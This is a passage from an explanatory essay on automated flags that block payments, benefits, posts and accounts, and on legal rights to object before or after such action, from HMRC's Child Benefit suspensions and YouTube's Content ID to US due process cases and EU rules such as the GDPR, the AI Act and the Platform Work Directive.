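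*Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction* (2017), by Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, cites an industry estimate that only one in five card payments declared fraudulent really is, a precision of 20%. The paper's new model, tested on 1.85 million transactions from a large bank, produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's own system. If a bank with a precision of 20% achieved the same cut and still caught as much fraud, its precision would rise to about 35%. Most of the customers it blocked would still be innocent, which is tolerable if they can clear the flag from their phones in seconds but much less so if they have to wait four days.

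Even if every bank published its release rate, that rate would differ from its error rate. In the invented example of 100 blocked payments, a bank that released every confirmed payment would release about 76, but nearly ten of those would be scams. It would also keep 3.5 genuine payments blocked because the customers didn't answer. To measure its mistakes, the bank would have to check which released payments customers later reported as fraud, and ask a sample of customers whose payments it refused what they had been trying to buy.

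### Child benefit stopped on travel records

The British government has published better figures for a mass suspension of benefits. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, administers Child Benefit, a regular payment to people raising children. In 2025 HMRC compared its list of claimants with Home Office airline data to find families who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. The comparison needed no AI, but it still produced flags, and HMRC acted on them before hearing from the families.

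The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, reports in *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* that HMRC had suspended 23,794 claims by October 2025. By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed that 59% of these claims, from about 14,000 families, were eligible, so at most 41% of the flags were right.

Other published totals measure slightly different things. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* puts the number of wrongly suspended families at around 13,700. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee notes that by January 2026 HMRC reported having reinstated over 70% of the initial cases. This share is probably higher than 59% because HMRC restarted some payments before confirming that the families were eligible. The NAO says that over 8,000 eligible claimants lost their payments "without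 warning", a figure that may cover only part of the larger group.

Many of the travel records were incomplete or misleading. Simon Pilbrow took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023 and flew both ways through Heathrow. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that two years later HMRC wrote to him that it had no record of his return and had stopped his benefit, and asked him to complete a 12-page form. Sharna Vincent's family booked a trip to Portugal but never went because of a serious illness, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data*. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports that some families from Northern Ireland appeared never to have come back because they had flown home through airports in the Republic of Ireland.

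HMRC held evidence that could have cleared many of these parents. In a 2024 pilot, it first checked its Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which show the tax that employers deduct from wages. A parent whose British employer paid her last month has probably not emigrated. HMRC dropped this check when it expanded the scheme, and the NAO found that this led to many more eligible claimants losing their payments. With a precision of 41% and the same invented values as before, the check-first rule would favour checking if wrongly stopping a family's benefit is at least 1.1 times as bad as stopping an invalid claim late.

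HMRC can't use the PAYE check to clear a parent who is self-employed or at home with a baby. Those parents would need to supply evidence themselves, and a letter from a school or family doctor would be much easier to find than proof of a return flight two years earlier.

HMRC began correcting the scheme in mid-October 2025. It brought back the PAYE check, restarted some payments automatically, and let parents confirm their eligibility by phone. By mid-November it had automatically reinstated about 40% of the eligible claimants. It couldn't tell the NAO how long, on average, families had waited for their payments to be reinstated. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, an average of about £63 each.

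When HMRC relaunched the scheme in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments, and let them send evidence online. Waiting a month costs little. At 2025 rates, a family with two children received about £188 a month. If all of the roughly 9,750 claims that HMRC had not confirmed were invalid and each was for two children, an extra month of payments would have cost about £1.8 million. HMRC estimated that the first round saved £60 million, and it could have tried to recover the extra payment from anyone who had moved abroad.

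## Objecting before a post or account is taken down

When HMRC relaunched its Child Benefit checks, it gave parents a month to reply before it stopped any money. Large online platforms usually act before the uploader can object. Software detects a post that seems to break a rule, and the platform removes it and notifies the uploader, who can then appeal. TikTok removed about 189 million videos in the second quarter of 2025, roughly 164 million of them by automation. YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos under its Community Guidelines in the second half of 2025, according to Google's *Transparency Center*.

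No platform could discuss each of those videos with its uploader before removing it. But if software scans a post while the user is still writing or uploading it, the platform can ask her a question with almost no effort. It can warn her before she posts, or show her a copyright match while the file uploads. It can also let her edit or delete a post before recording a penalty, or leave the post up while she and the person complaining argue about it.

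### Warnings before posting

The best-known test of a warning is a Twitter experiment that Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico reported in 2022. It randomly divided users into two groups. When users in the first group were about to post a tweet that software had flagged as offensive, they saw a prompt to reconsider and could send, edit or delete the tweet. This group posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the second group, which saw no prompt.

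That effect is modest, given that people revised or abandoned about three in ten of the tweets that triggered a prompt. Many of the revised tweets were about as offensive as the originals. Instagram has reported that users edited or deleted about half of the comments it warned them about, but it gave no comparison group, and some people would have edited or deleted their comments without a warning.

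The prompt also lets people object quickly. A woman who has affectionately called her brother an idiot can press "send", and the software accepts her answer as final. Twitter could allow this because it would have left most rude tweets up anyway. If a platform would otherwise remove the post, it can't let everyone overrule the software with one tap, so it has to decide what evidence to accept.

A warning is more useful when it identifies what is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this kind of warning on Reddit, where volunteer moderators wrote rules that software checked while people drafted their posts. For example, a poster might learn that her title lacked a required tag. In a randomised experiment with 97,616 users, those who received this guidance made more posts that were still up three days later, and moderators had less work. Because the rules were simple, the software could identify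 the exact problem. When a system only scores a post as 87% likely to be harassment, the poster learns much less about what to change.

Neither result shows how many people gave up on something harmless. The same doubt applies to a notice that Meta has shown to users whose posts may break its rules, which lets them delete the posts themselves. According to its Oversight Board, Meta sent these notices about more than 100 million posts over 12 weeks in 2023, and users deleted over 20% of those posts. Some of those users presumably agreed that they had broken a rule, while others had broken no rule but didn't want to risk a penalty. A third button, "I think this is allowed", would help separate the two groups if an honest mistake carried no extra penalty.

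### A copyright check during upload

YouTube's Content ID software compares uploads with reference files that music labels, film studios and other rights holders supply. A match produces a claim, and the rights holder has already chosen whether to block the video, track its audience or take its advertising income. In 2024 rights holders took the income in over 90% of cases, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

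That choice matters more than the speed of any appeal. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* explains that a longer video usually stays viewable when the claimant only wants income or data. The two sides can then spend weeks disputing the money, which YouTube can redirect later, while people keep watching the video. But a vertical video of one to three minutes, which YouTube calls a Short, is blocked under any active claim, even if the claimant would have accepted the income instead.

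The uploader can learn about the match before anyone else sees the video. According to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, she is notified while uploading such a Short and can then remove the claimed material or file a dispute. Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* that, since November 2026, uploaders outside the European Economic Area can also replace a claimed song with one of four AI-made instrumentals.

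The woman with the video about the town council could use this the evening before the vote. She would lose a song she had a licence for, but her neighbours would see the video in time, and she might reasonably decide that was worth it. This wouldn't work for a singer whose video consists of the song.

If the woman disputes the claim on the basis of her licence, she will miss the vote. A claimant has 30 days to answer an ordinary dispute. For a blocked video, she may be able to go straight to an appeal, which the claimant has seven days to answer, according to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*. But a claimant who rejects her appeal can file a formal removal request, and if that request is valid, her channel gets a copyright strike. She can lose the channel if it gets three strikes within 90 days.

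A newer kind of claim on YouTube lets people object to AI-made imitations of their face or voice. These claims can block a video but do not result in a strike, and YouTube added four categories for disputing them in August 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*.

### The 2022 ruling on upload filters

In the European Union, copyright law partly drives platforms' decisions to block uploads. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes large content-sharing platforms directly liable for copyrighted material that their users upload. They can avoid liability by making their best efforts to get a licence, to block works that rights holders have identified, and to remove anything rights holders report and keep it off the site. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the blocking duties, arguing that they forced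 platforms to filter everything their users posted.

In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the court agreed about the filters but upheld the law. The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) points out that the court saw no current alternative to automatic recognition tools. Filtering therefore limited freedom of expression, but the court held that the directive's safeguards justified the limit. A filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate that freedom. The law also may not require platforms to block content if they would need an "independent assessment" to tell whether it is unlawful.

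A filter detects matches, but a match can be lawful. A parody may contain the same ten seconds of a song as a pirated copy. Brieske and Peukert, in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?*, read the judgment together with the European Commission's guidance and an adviser's opinion to the court. They find broad agreement that restoring lawful posts after a complaint is not enough, and that filters should block only manifest infringements. Ambiguous uploads should go online first. This comes close to a right to object before the action, although the uploader doesn't have to say anything to benefit.

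The court left each country to work out how a machine should recognise a manifest infringement. Germany had tried to do so 11 months earlier.

### Germany's presumption that some uses are lawful

Germany's *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021) requires a platform that blocks uploads automatically to leave some of them online until someone has decided a complaint about them. The law identifies these uploads using measurements that software can make. They must combine borrowed material with other content and contain less than half of the borrowed work, although they may include a whole picture. They must also either be a minor use or be marked by the uploader as legally permitted.

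A minor use is at most:

- 15 seconds of a film or video
- 15 seconds of a soundtrack
- 160 characters of a text
- 125 kilobytes of a photograph or graphic

The uploader must have no commercial purpose or earn only an insignificant amount from the upload. These uploads stay online without any action on her part.

Users need to mark longer uses as legally permitted. If the software is about to block such an upload, the platform must tell the user about the rights holder's request and explain that she needs a legal permission, such as the ones for quotation, parody and pastiche. It must also let her mark the upload as permitted. If the upload qualifies, it then goes online, and the platform informs the rights holder, who can complain.

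Sometimes the software finds the match only after the video is online, perhaps because a label has just registered the song. The platform must then give the same information. A video that meets the other conditions counts as lawful for 48 hours even without a mark, so the uploader has time to add one.

Complaints are free, and both sides get to comment. An impartial human must decide without undue delay, and within a week at most.

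| What someone uploads | What happens until a complaint is decided |
|---|---|
| A family video with 12 seconds of a song | It stays online |
| A parody with 40 seconds of a four-minute song, marked as permitted | It stays online |
| The same parody without the mark | The platform can block it |
| A whole song | The platform can block it |
| A clip of a football match that is still being played | The platform can block it if the rights holder has asked for this |
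| Either of the first two, after a trusted rights holder objects | The platform must block it immediately |

The last row describes the "red button", which lets a trusted rights holder have an upload blocked while the complaint runs. A person must first look at the upload, and the rights holder must then declare that the use isn't lawful and that it substantially harms the work's earnings. This exception and the one for live sport make sense because a new film can lose much of its value in a weekend, and a match in an afternoon.

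Uploaders can have urgent deadlines too, but the law gives them no equivalent button. The woman with the council video is fine if she uses 15 seconds of the song and earns nothing from it. If she uses 40 seconds, her licence doesn't entitle her to mark the video, because the mark is for permissions the law itself gives, such as parody. The platform must not block licensed uses, but if its software blocks hers anyway, she has to complain and may wait a week. A button for licensed users who face a deadline, with penalties for lying, would be a modest addition.

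Marking a use can also cost the uploader money. The law protects her from copyright liability for a minor use until the complaint is over, but not for a longer use that she marks. The platform is protected in both cases, but it must pay authors for parodies and similar uses even though they are lawful. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Germany attempts to square the circle in its implementation of Article 17* (2021) warns that this duty to pay encourages platforms to block doubtful cases.

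Brieske and Peukert checked whether platforms had adopted the rule. They collected 514 documents from eight services, including YouTube, TikTok and Facebook, at four points between July and November 2021. No service clearly explained how to mark a use as lawful before the software blocked it, and none fully met all six duties they examined. They didn't upload test videos, so the services may have offered more than their help pages described, though uploaders wouldn't use an option they couldn't find.

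The study attributes this to unequal penalties. A platform that fails to block infringing material can owe damages, while one that repeatedly blocks lawful material faces at most a court order to stop, which only a users' association can seek. Platforms therefore have a stronger incentive to block infringing material than to avoid blocking lawful material. The study is now five years old, and YouTube introduced its faster appeal for blocked videos in September 2022, possibly in response to laws like Germany's.

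Few other countries have gone this far. Nobre (2026), in *The Post-DSM Copyright Report*, counts five EU countries with specific safeguards before blocking: Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany and Sweden. Another 19 mostly repeat the directive's general wording, and Italy, Lithuania and Spain have no such safeguard. The European Commission opened a review of the directive in May (*Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules*, 2026), which could lead to a common rule.

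### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

For posts in general, EU users rely on the Digital Services Act, which has applied to most platforms since February 2024. A platform that removes a post, makes it harder to find or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or rule it is based on, whether software detected the post or made the decision, and how to challenge it. The user then has at least six months to complain for free. Qualified staff must supervise the answer, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. Small companies do not have to provide this complaint process.

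A statement of reasons can fix the most common failure in the shops, where staff told people to leave without saying why. But the platform only has to send it by the date the restriction begins, so it can remove the post and give its reasons at the same time. The complaint comes after the removal, and the Act requires only that the platform handle it in a timely manner. A complaint about the council video could succeed two weeks after the vote without the platform missing any fixed deadline.

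The Act does require platforms to warn users before one type of action, the mandatory suspension of people who frequently post manifestly illegal material. The warning gives them a chance to stop or object, but the requirement doesn't cover someone who loses an account over a single flag. Data protection law provides separate rights.

Platforms have filed billions of these statements in a public EU database. The European Commission has said that EU users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions since 2024 and that platforms reversed about 30% of them, or almost 50 million. That rate covers only challenged decisions, so it doesn't show that 30% of all removals are mistakes.

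### What a reversal rate leaves out

People who believe they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. Two hypothetical platforms show how little the published figures can reveal. On appeal, reviewers at both platforms reverse 80% of mistaken removals and 5% of correct ones.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Mistaken removals | 50,000 | 10,000 |
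| Appeals against mistaken removals | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Reversals | about 4,240 | about 4,240 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 43% | 43% |
| Reversals as a share of removals | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| True share of removals that were mistakes | 5% | 1% |

Platform A makes five times as many mistakes as Platform B, but its users appeal only one mistake in ten, perhaps because the form is hard to find. Platform B's users appeal half, so the two companies would publish identical statistics. A critic who quoted the 43% and a spokesman who quoted the 0.4% would both be wrong about how often either platform makes mistakes.

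*Article 17*, a Kluwer Copyright Blog assessment of the copyright directive after five years, estimates how often YouTube wrongly blocks videos. Uploaders filed 94,343 fast appeals against blocked videos in the second half of 2023. About 45% failed, which leaves some 50,000 wrongly blocked videos. Dividing these by all 1.02 billion Content ID claims gives an apparent false-positive rate of 0.005%, and the article concludes that wrongful blocking is real but extremely marginal.

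This calculation can't show that, though it may be true. Over 90% of the claims concerned advertising income and blocked nothing, so the share of blocking claims that uploaders overturned was at least ten times higher, about 0.05%. The numerator also leaves out uploaders who used the slower dispute process, swapped the song or gave up. The digital rights group EFF argues that fear of strikes keeps many people from disputing claims.

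In 2024, uploaders disputed roughly 12 million automated claims, or 0.54% of the total, and TorrentFreak reports that over 65% of all disputes ended in their favour. Successful disputes would then be about 0.35% of claims, 70 times the other estimate. Most of these claims took income but left the video up, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing. A successful dispute also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone found the claimant wrong. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a claim expires if the claimant doesn't reply within 30 days. Uploaders won many disputes because the claimant dropped the claim or didn't reply.

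An appeal can also fail when the claim was wrong. In October 2026 a company called Media Nov Records used an automated tool to claim Samantha Shokin's recording of "Bre Petrunko", a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. YouTube removed the video, gave Shokin's channel a strike and rejected both of her appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter at 404 Media. If the reporter hadn't written, anyone counting appeals would have recorded both rejections as correct.

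The number of videos YouTube removes for copyright is uncertain. *Copyright moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2024) describes a study of 83,676 videos in Germany and France, in which YouTube attributed many removals to "unknown reasons" or a deleted account. The researchers argue that copyright was often the indirect cause.

A platform could estimate how many of its removals were mistakes by having independent reviewers decide a random sample of them again, whether or not the uploader had appealed. A sample of a few thousand would give a better estimate than millions of appeals. The reviewers would need to contact some of the uploaders, because a video doesn't show whether its uploader had a licence.

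### Accounts closed over suspected child abuse material

In the summer of 2025, the BBC reported on Instagram users whom Meta had accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, which they denied. One was a student in London who was starting to earn money from art commissions through his account. Meta restored several accounts after the BBC asked about them, and more than 100 other people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them too.

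We can't tell from those messages how often Meta is wrong, because people who have lost an account have good reason to contact a journalist, and a guilty person would also deny the accusation. But the restored accounts are hard to explain unless Meta made mistakes that it failed to correct on appeal. The accusation is also far worse than most, and some users described severe stress over it.

The case for removing this material immediately is very strong. Every further view of an abuse image harms the child in it, and no uploader has a legitimate interest in keeping such an image online while somebody considers an objection. If the flag is wrong, the platform hides an innocent parent's holiday picture for a while. Under the check-first rule, a platform should therefore hide the image even if most of its flags are false, because acting late does far more harm than acting wrongly.

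Closing the account is a separate decision with different harms. A person can lose years of photographs and messages, and sometimes their income. In 2022 the New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photos and the company closed his account, so he also lost his email and phone number. Police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. His messages with the doctor's office were evidence that no reviewer could have found in the photos.

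What happens after a flag should depend on how the software found the image. Many platforms compare uploads with digital fingerprints of images that investigators or trained staff have already identified as abuse. A match is strong evidence that the image shows abuse, though someone may have hijacked the account. Other software tries to recognise new abuse images, which are so rare that even accurate software can produce mostly wrong flags. Suppose people store a billion photos, and one in a million is a new abuse image. Software that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags one innocent photo in 100,000 would raise 900 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. If a company closed accounts based on those flags alone, it would mostly be punishing innocent people.

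A platform could instead hide the image, stop the account from posting or sending messages, and keep a copy of everything as evidence. American law requires the platform to report apparent child abuse material to a national clearing house, and it shouldn't warn a suspect before the police can act. Once it is safe to warn the user, the platform can ask for an explanation before permanently deleting anything. The user could keep access to their email in the meantime. India's bank rules similarly distinguish between holding a suspicious sum and freezing an entire account.

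### Uploaders who would abuse an early objection

With less serious material, the main worry about early objections is that dishonest people will use them too, for example by marking pirated videos as "permitted". The German law's size limits prevent much of this damage, because a whole film isn't presumed lawful even if the uploader marks it as permitted. An uploader who repeatedly marks uses wrongly also loses the option to mark them for a reasonable period. Someone could get around that by using new accounts, so platforms might sensibly limit how many marked videos a new account can publish in a day.

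A warning can also teach people how to evade the software. If a check during upload reports a match, a pirate can speed up the film slightly and try again until the match disappears. A harasser can respell a slur until the prompt no longer appears. But the platform can see these attempts and easily tell someone who uploads the same film 12 times from someone who swaps a song once. It could stop giving instant results after the third try and send the upload to a reviewer.

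YouTube's reviewers judged that more than 6% of the removal requests made through its public web form in 2025 were probably false claims of ownership. In a system that removes videos before hearing objections, each of those requests could take down an honest person's video. The German law lets platforms and users claim damages from anyone who deliberately or negligently demands the blocking of a work that belongs to someone else or to nobody. A claimant who does this repeatedly temporarily loses access to the blocking procedures. After an abusive claim on a work that is free for everyone to use, such as an old folk song, the platform must also do its best to prevent the work from being blocked again, so that later users don't have to prove that nobody owns it.

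## When the law requires a hearing before the action

HMRC began giving families a month to prove their eligibility only after it had wrongly stopped thousands of payments. An American agency would probably have had to hear from the families before stopping the payments. The US Constitution forbids federal and state governments from taking a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law", and the Supreme Court has held that for some losses this requires a hearing beforehand. The rule binds only government, so it does not protect a shopper thrown out by a private guard or a customer whose bank blocks a transfer.

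### Goldberg, Eldridge and Loudermill

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged how the city ended welfare payments. The city gave seven days' notice and accepted a written reply, but a recipient could argue her case in person only after the money had stopped. The Supreme Court held that this was too late, because someone on welfare may have nothing else to live on while she waits. The city had to give its reasons, let her speak and question hostile witnesses, and have an impartial official decide, all before it stopped paying.

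Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court refused to extend this to disability benefits. It set out three factors that American judges still use:

1. How much the person stands to lose.
2. How likely the existing procedure is to take it from her by mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk.
3. What the safeguard would cost the government in money and administration.

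The Court thought disability benefits differed from welfare because eligibility doesn't depend on poverty and is decided mostly from doctors' written reports, which a hearing would do less to improve. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that after George Eldridge's payments stopped, his family lost their home and furniture and had to sleep in one bed.

An agency can't use Mathews v. Eldridge to justify stopping payments without warning. Before ending Eldridge's payments, officials sent him a questionnaire, told him their tentative decision and the reasons for it, and invited him to respond in writing. He lost his claim to an oral hearing beforehand.

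*Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) describes a much shorter procedure. James Loudermill, a school security guard, had written on his job application that he had no felony convictions. The board found a grand larceny conviction and dismissed him for dishonesty without asking him about it. He said he had thought the offence was a misdemeanour, and the record of his conviction, though accurate, couldn't show whether he had lied.

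The Court held that a public employee with a protected job must get notice of the charge, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to reply before dismissal. A full hearing can follow, so the first conversation need only be "an initial check against mistaken decisions". The Court added that dismissal may not be the right response even when the facts are clear, and that the employee's best chance to argue for leniency comes before the employer acts.

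This nearly meets the four conditions for a working challenge, and it might take ten minutes. An agency could do the same with a flag by telling the person what the software found, showing her the record behind it, and asking for her response.

### The three factors applied to a flagged family

Suppose an American state pays $500 a month to poor families who live there. Its AI system analyzes where they use their benefit cards and flags 1,000 families who seem to have moved away. The state could suspend all their payments immediately and hear appeals three months later. Or it could write to the families, call them, and keep paying for another half month while they reply.

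The first factor strongly favours the families, since the payment may be most of their income. The second depends on the flag's precision. If precision is 41%, the highest that HMRC's travel flags could have achieved, 590 of the 1,000 families still live in the state. Suppose 80% of those 590 can show this in time, and each case costs $30 in staff time.

| | Precision of 41% | Precision of 99% |
|---|---|---|
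| Families wrongly flagged | 590 | 10 |
| Wrongful suspensions that a hearing prevents | 472 | 8 |
| Extra benefit paid to families who have moved | $102,500 | $247,500 |
| Staff time | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of preventing one wrongful suspension | about $280 | about $34,700 |

At the lower precision, the state spends $280 to keep a family from losing $1,500 over three months, and it would struggle to argue that this is a heavy burden. Its argument is much stronger at the higher precision. But *Goldberg* is still the law for welfare, so a state probably couldn't avoid the hearing by buying better software. The calculation matters more for benefits that resemble Eldridge's.

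The test concerns the whole procedure, so the relevant error rate is the one after any staff check. If staff first checked payroll records and cleared half of the wrongly flagged families, 705 suspensions would remain, and 42% of them would still be wrong.

The three factors closely resemble the check-first rule given earlier. The person's loss corresponds to $H$, the risk of error to $1-p$, the value of the safeguard to $r$, and the government's burden to $pD + c$. But judges don't put numbers into a formula, and they often lack a reliable $p$. In *Mathews*, the two sides offered reversal rates of 58.6% and 3.3% for the same programme, because one counted only appealed decisions and the other counted all decisions.

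The test also relies on averages. The Court said that the risk of error in most cases should determine the procedure, "not the rare exceptions". This is a weakness because, as a system improves, the few people it still gets wrong have a weaker claim to be heard. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the test leaves out the dignity of taking part in a decision about oneself, which people may value even if the decision would have been correct without their involvement.

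### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan let a software system called MiDAS decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. The state gave people a chance to reply first, through a questionnaire that MiDAS often sent to online accounts they had stopped using. If they didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS treated that as grounds for a finding of fraud. The state then took money from their wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed about 22,000 cases that MiDAS had decided alone and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong.

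In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state agreed to pay $20 million. An unanswered questionnaire in an account the person no longer uses is almost no evidence of fraud, so a rule that treats silence as guilt should at least require evidence that the person received the notice.

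Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* reports recommendations from a workshop of American officials, technologists and lawyers on how agencies can meet these duties. A notice should tell people, in terms they can understand and act on, that a decision rests on an automated process. People should also be able to raise legally relevant facts that the software didn't take into account. In the invented state, the legal question is where a family lives, but the software checks only where they shop. A mother who has spent two months across the border nursing her father can accept that every transaction on the list is accurate and still prove that the flag is wrong.

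The same workshop recommended that agencies not use AI techniques that make a decision impossible to contest. It also recommended that agencies write contestability into their contracts, so that a supplier couldn't refuse to explain a decision by calling its software a trade secret. The contract has to include this before the first flag, because a caseworker on the phone can't explain evidence that the supplier has never shown her.

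### When government may act first

American governments can act before a hearing if waiting would be dangerous. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize poultry that inspectors thought was rotten, leaving the owner to sue afterwards. The risk of losing money rarely creates that kind of emergency. If the hypothetical state pays an ineligible family for another two weeks, it loses $250 and can try to recover it.

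A flag about someone who works with children is different. If software matches a nursery worker to a sex offender, a public nursery should send her home at once, even though the match may be wrong. The nursery can limit the harm to her by suspending her with pay while somebody compares her fingerprints with the offender's, as *Loudermill* suggests for employers who fear keeping someone at work.

The government also has more freedom to act first when someone independent has already examined the accusation. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), a university suspended one of its police officers without pay after other police arrested him and charged him with drug offenses. The Court held that he had no right to a hearing before the suspension, partly because the charges showed that there were reasonable grounds for it. An agency would have a weak argument that an AI flag gives the same assurance, because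 the flag comes from the agency's own system and no outsider has examined the case. The argument would be even weaker if most flags were wrong.

Police don't have to hold a hearing before an arrest either, but they need probable cause, meaning enough evidence to make guilt reasonably likely. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a November ruling by a federal judge in Kentucky that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Alain Vizcay Osorio had gone to jail over suspected cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. The ruling lets Osorio's lawsuit continue, but the judge has not found that the detective relied on the match alone. Still, a duty to look for other evidence would help people like him who don't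 learn of the flag until the police arrive.

### European and British rights, by when they take effect

European law applies to private companies as well as governments. But its rules on AI mostly require an organisation's own staff to be involved before the action, and give the flagged person a say only afterwards.

| Rule | Before the action | After the action | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
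| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | No fully automated decision with serious effects, unless an exception applies | Human intervention and a chance to contest | In force since 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A similar ban, but mainly for sensitive data | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | In force since February 2026 |
| AI Act, live face recognition by police | No decision with adverse legal effects based on the match alone | None in this rule | In force since February 2025 |
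| AI Act, biometric identification | Two people verify the match | None in this rule | Postponed to December 2027 |
| AI Act, right to explanation | None | An explanation of the AI system's role and the decision | Probably of no use until December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | A human decides to suspend an account | Review within two weeks of a request | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 |

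The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law permits them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. This provision doesn't say that any of this must happen before the decision takes effect, and the GDPR generally gives an organisation a month to act on a request. The man who has to pay his builder by Tuesday could therefore lose the builder even if his claim is valid.

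Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, provided they tell people about the decisions and allow them to respond, get a human involved and contest the result. The old restrictions largely still apply to sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. Under the police version of these rules, a force may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

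Under British data protection law, the bank therefore no longer needs special permission for a fully automated block. The bank's customer has to rely on the safeguards, which apply to decisions already taken, and on the separate rules about payment delays.

The EU's AI Act would require two people with the necessary competence and authority to separately verify a facial recognition match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police, border, immigration and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate, so the exception covers many of the settings where a false match does the most harm. The rule also doesn't apply to one-to-one checks, such as unlocking a phone or comparing a traveller with her own passport.

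The Act's right to explanation covers decisions that rely on certain "high-risk" systems, even if a human made the final decision. A person could use it if an agency relied on such a system to reduce or revoke their benefits. The bank's customer probably couldn't, because the high-risk category for credit scoring excludes AI that detects financial fraud. Ordinary content moderation is not on the high-risk list either, and users affected by it rely on the Digital Services Act instead.

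People cannot rely on these protections yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, explains that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to explanation is in a different chapter and starts earlier, but it depends on a system's classification as high-risk, so a court would probably not enforce it before that classification applies.

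### Suspending a worker's account

Delivery riders and drivers can lose their income when software suspects them of fraud or fails to recognise them in a selfie. In 2021 Uber Eats removed Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Britain, after automated face checks. He said the checks had repeatedly failed to recognise him, and he brought a discrimination claim that was settled in 2024.

Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The company must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and must reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. The directive also protects staff from dismissal or discipline for overriding the system. A reviewer who fears losing her job if she restores a fraudster's account has good reason to agree with the software, and most rules on human review don't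 address that pressure.

The worker can still lose two weeks' pay, because the human who makes the first decision doesn't have to speak to him. When a selfie check fails, companies could have a staff member make a short video call to the worker before suspending the account. The call would take less time than writing the reasons for the suspension.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive by itself doesn't normally create duties for a private company, so a rider in a country that has missed the deadline can't rely on the directive alone to enforce these rules against the platform.

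### The duty of public bodies to listen first

Older principles sometimes require European authorities to hear the person herself before they act. EU law gives people that right when an authority's decision under EU rules would significantly affect them. English judges have long imposed a similar duty on public bodies. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the Treasury should have given an Iranian bank notice and a chance to respond before cutting it off from Britain's financial markets. The Treasury said it was acting against Iran's nuclear programme, but a majority of the judges saw nothing that made giving notice impractical.

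That reasoning seems to apply to an agency that stops a family's benefit based on old travel records, since an ordinary family is much less likely than a sanctioned bank to use a warning to hide assets. The agency could reply that Parliament has provided an appeal, and judges sometimes accept that an appeal is enough. A shopper dealing with a private company can't rely on the principle.

### When a human only signs off

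Article 22 applies to solely automated decisions, so an organisation may try to avoid it by having an employee approve each flag. Courts have responded to this in two ways.

One way to challenge a flag is to ask whether the employee really decided. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers after its systems suggested fraud. It said that its staff had made the decisions, and an Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in 2023, holding that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

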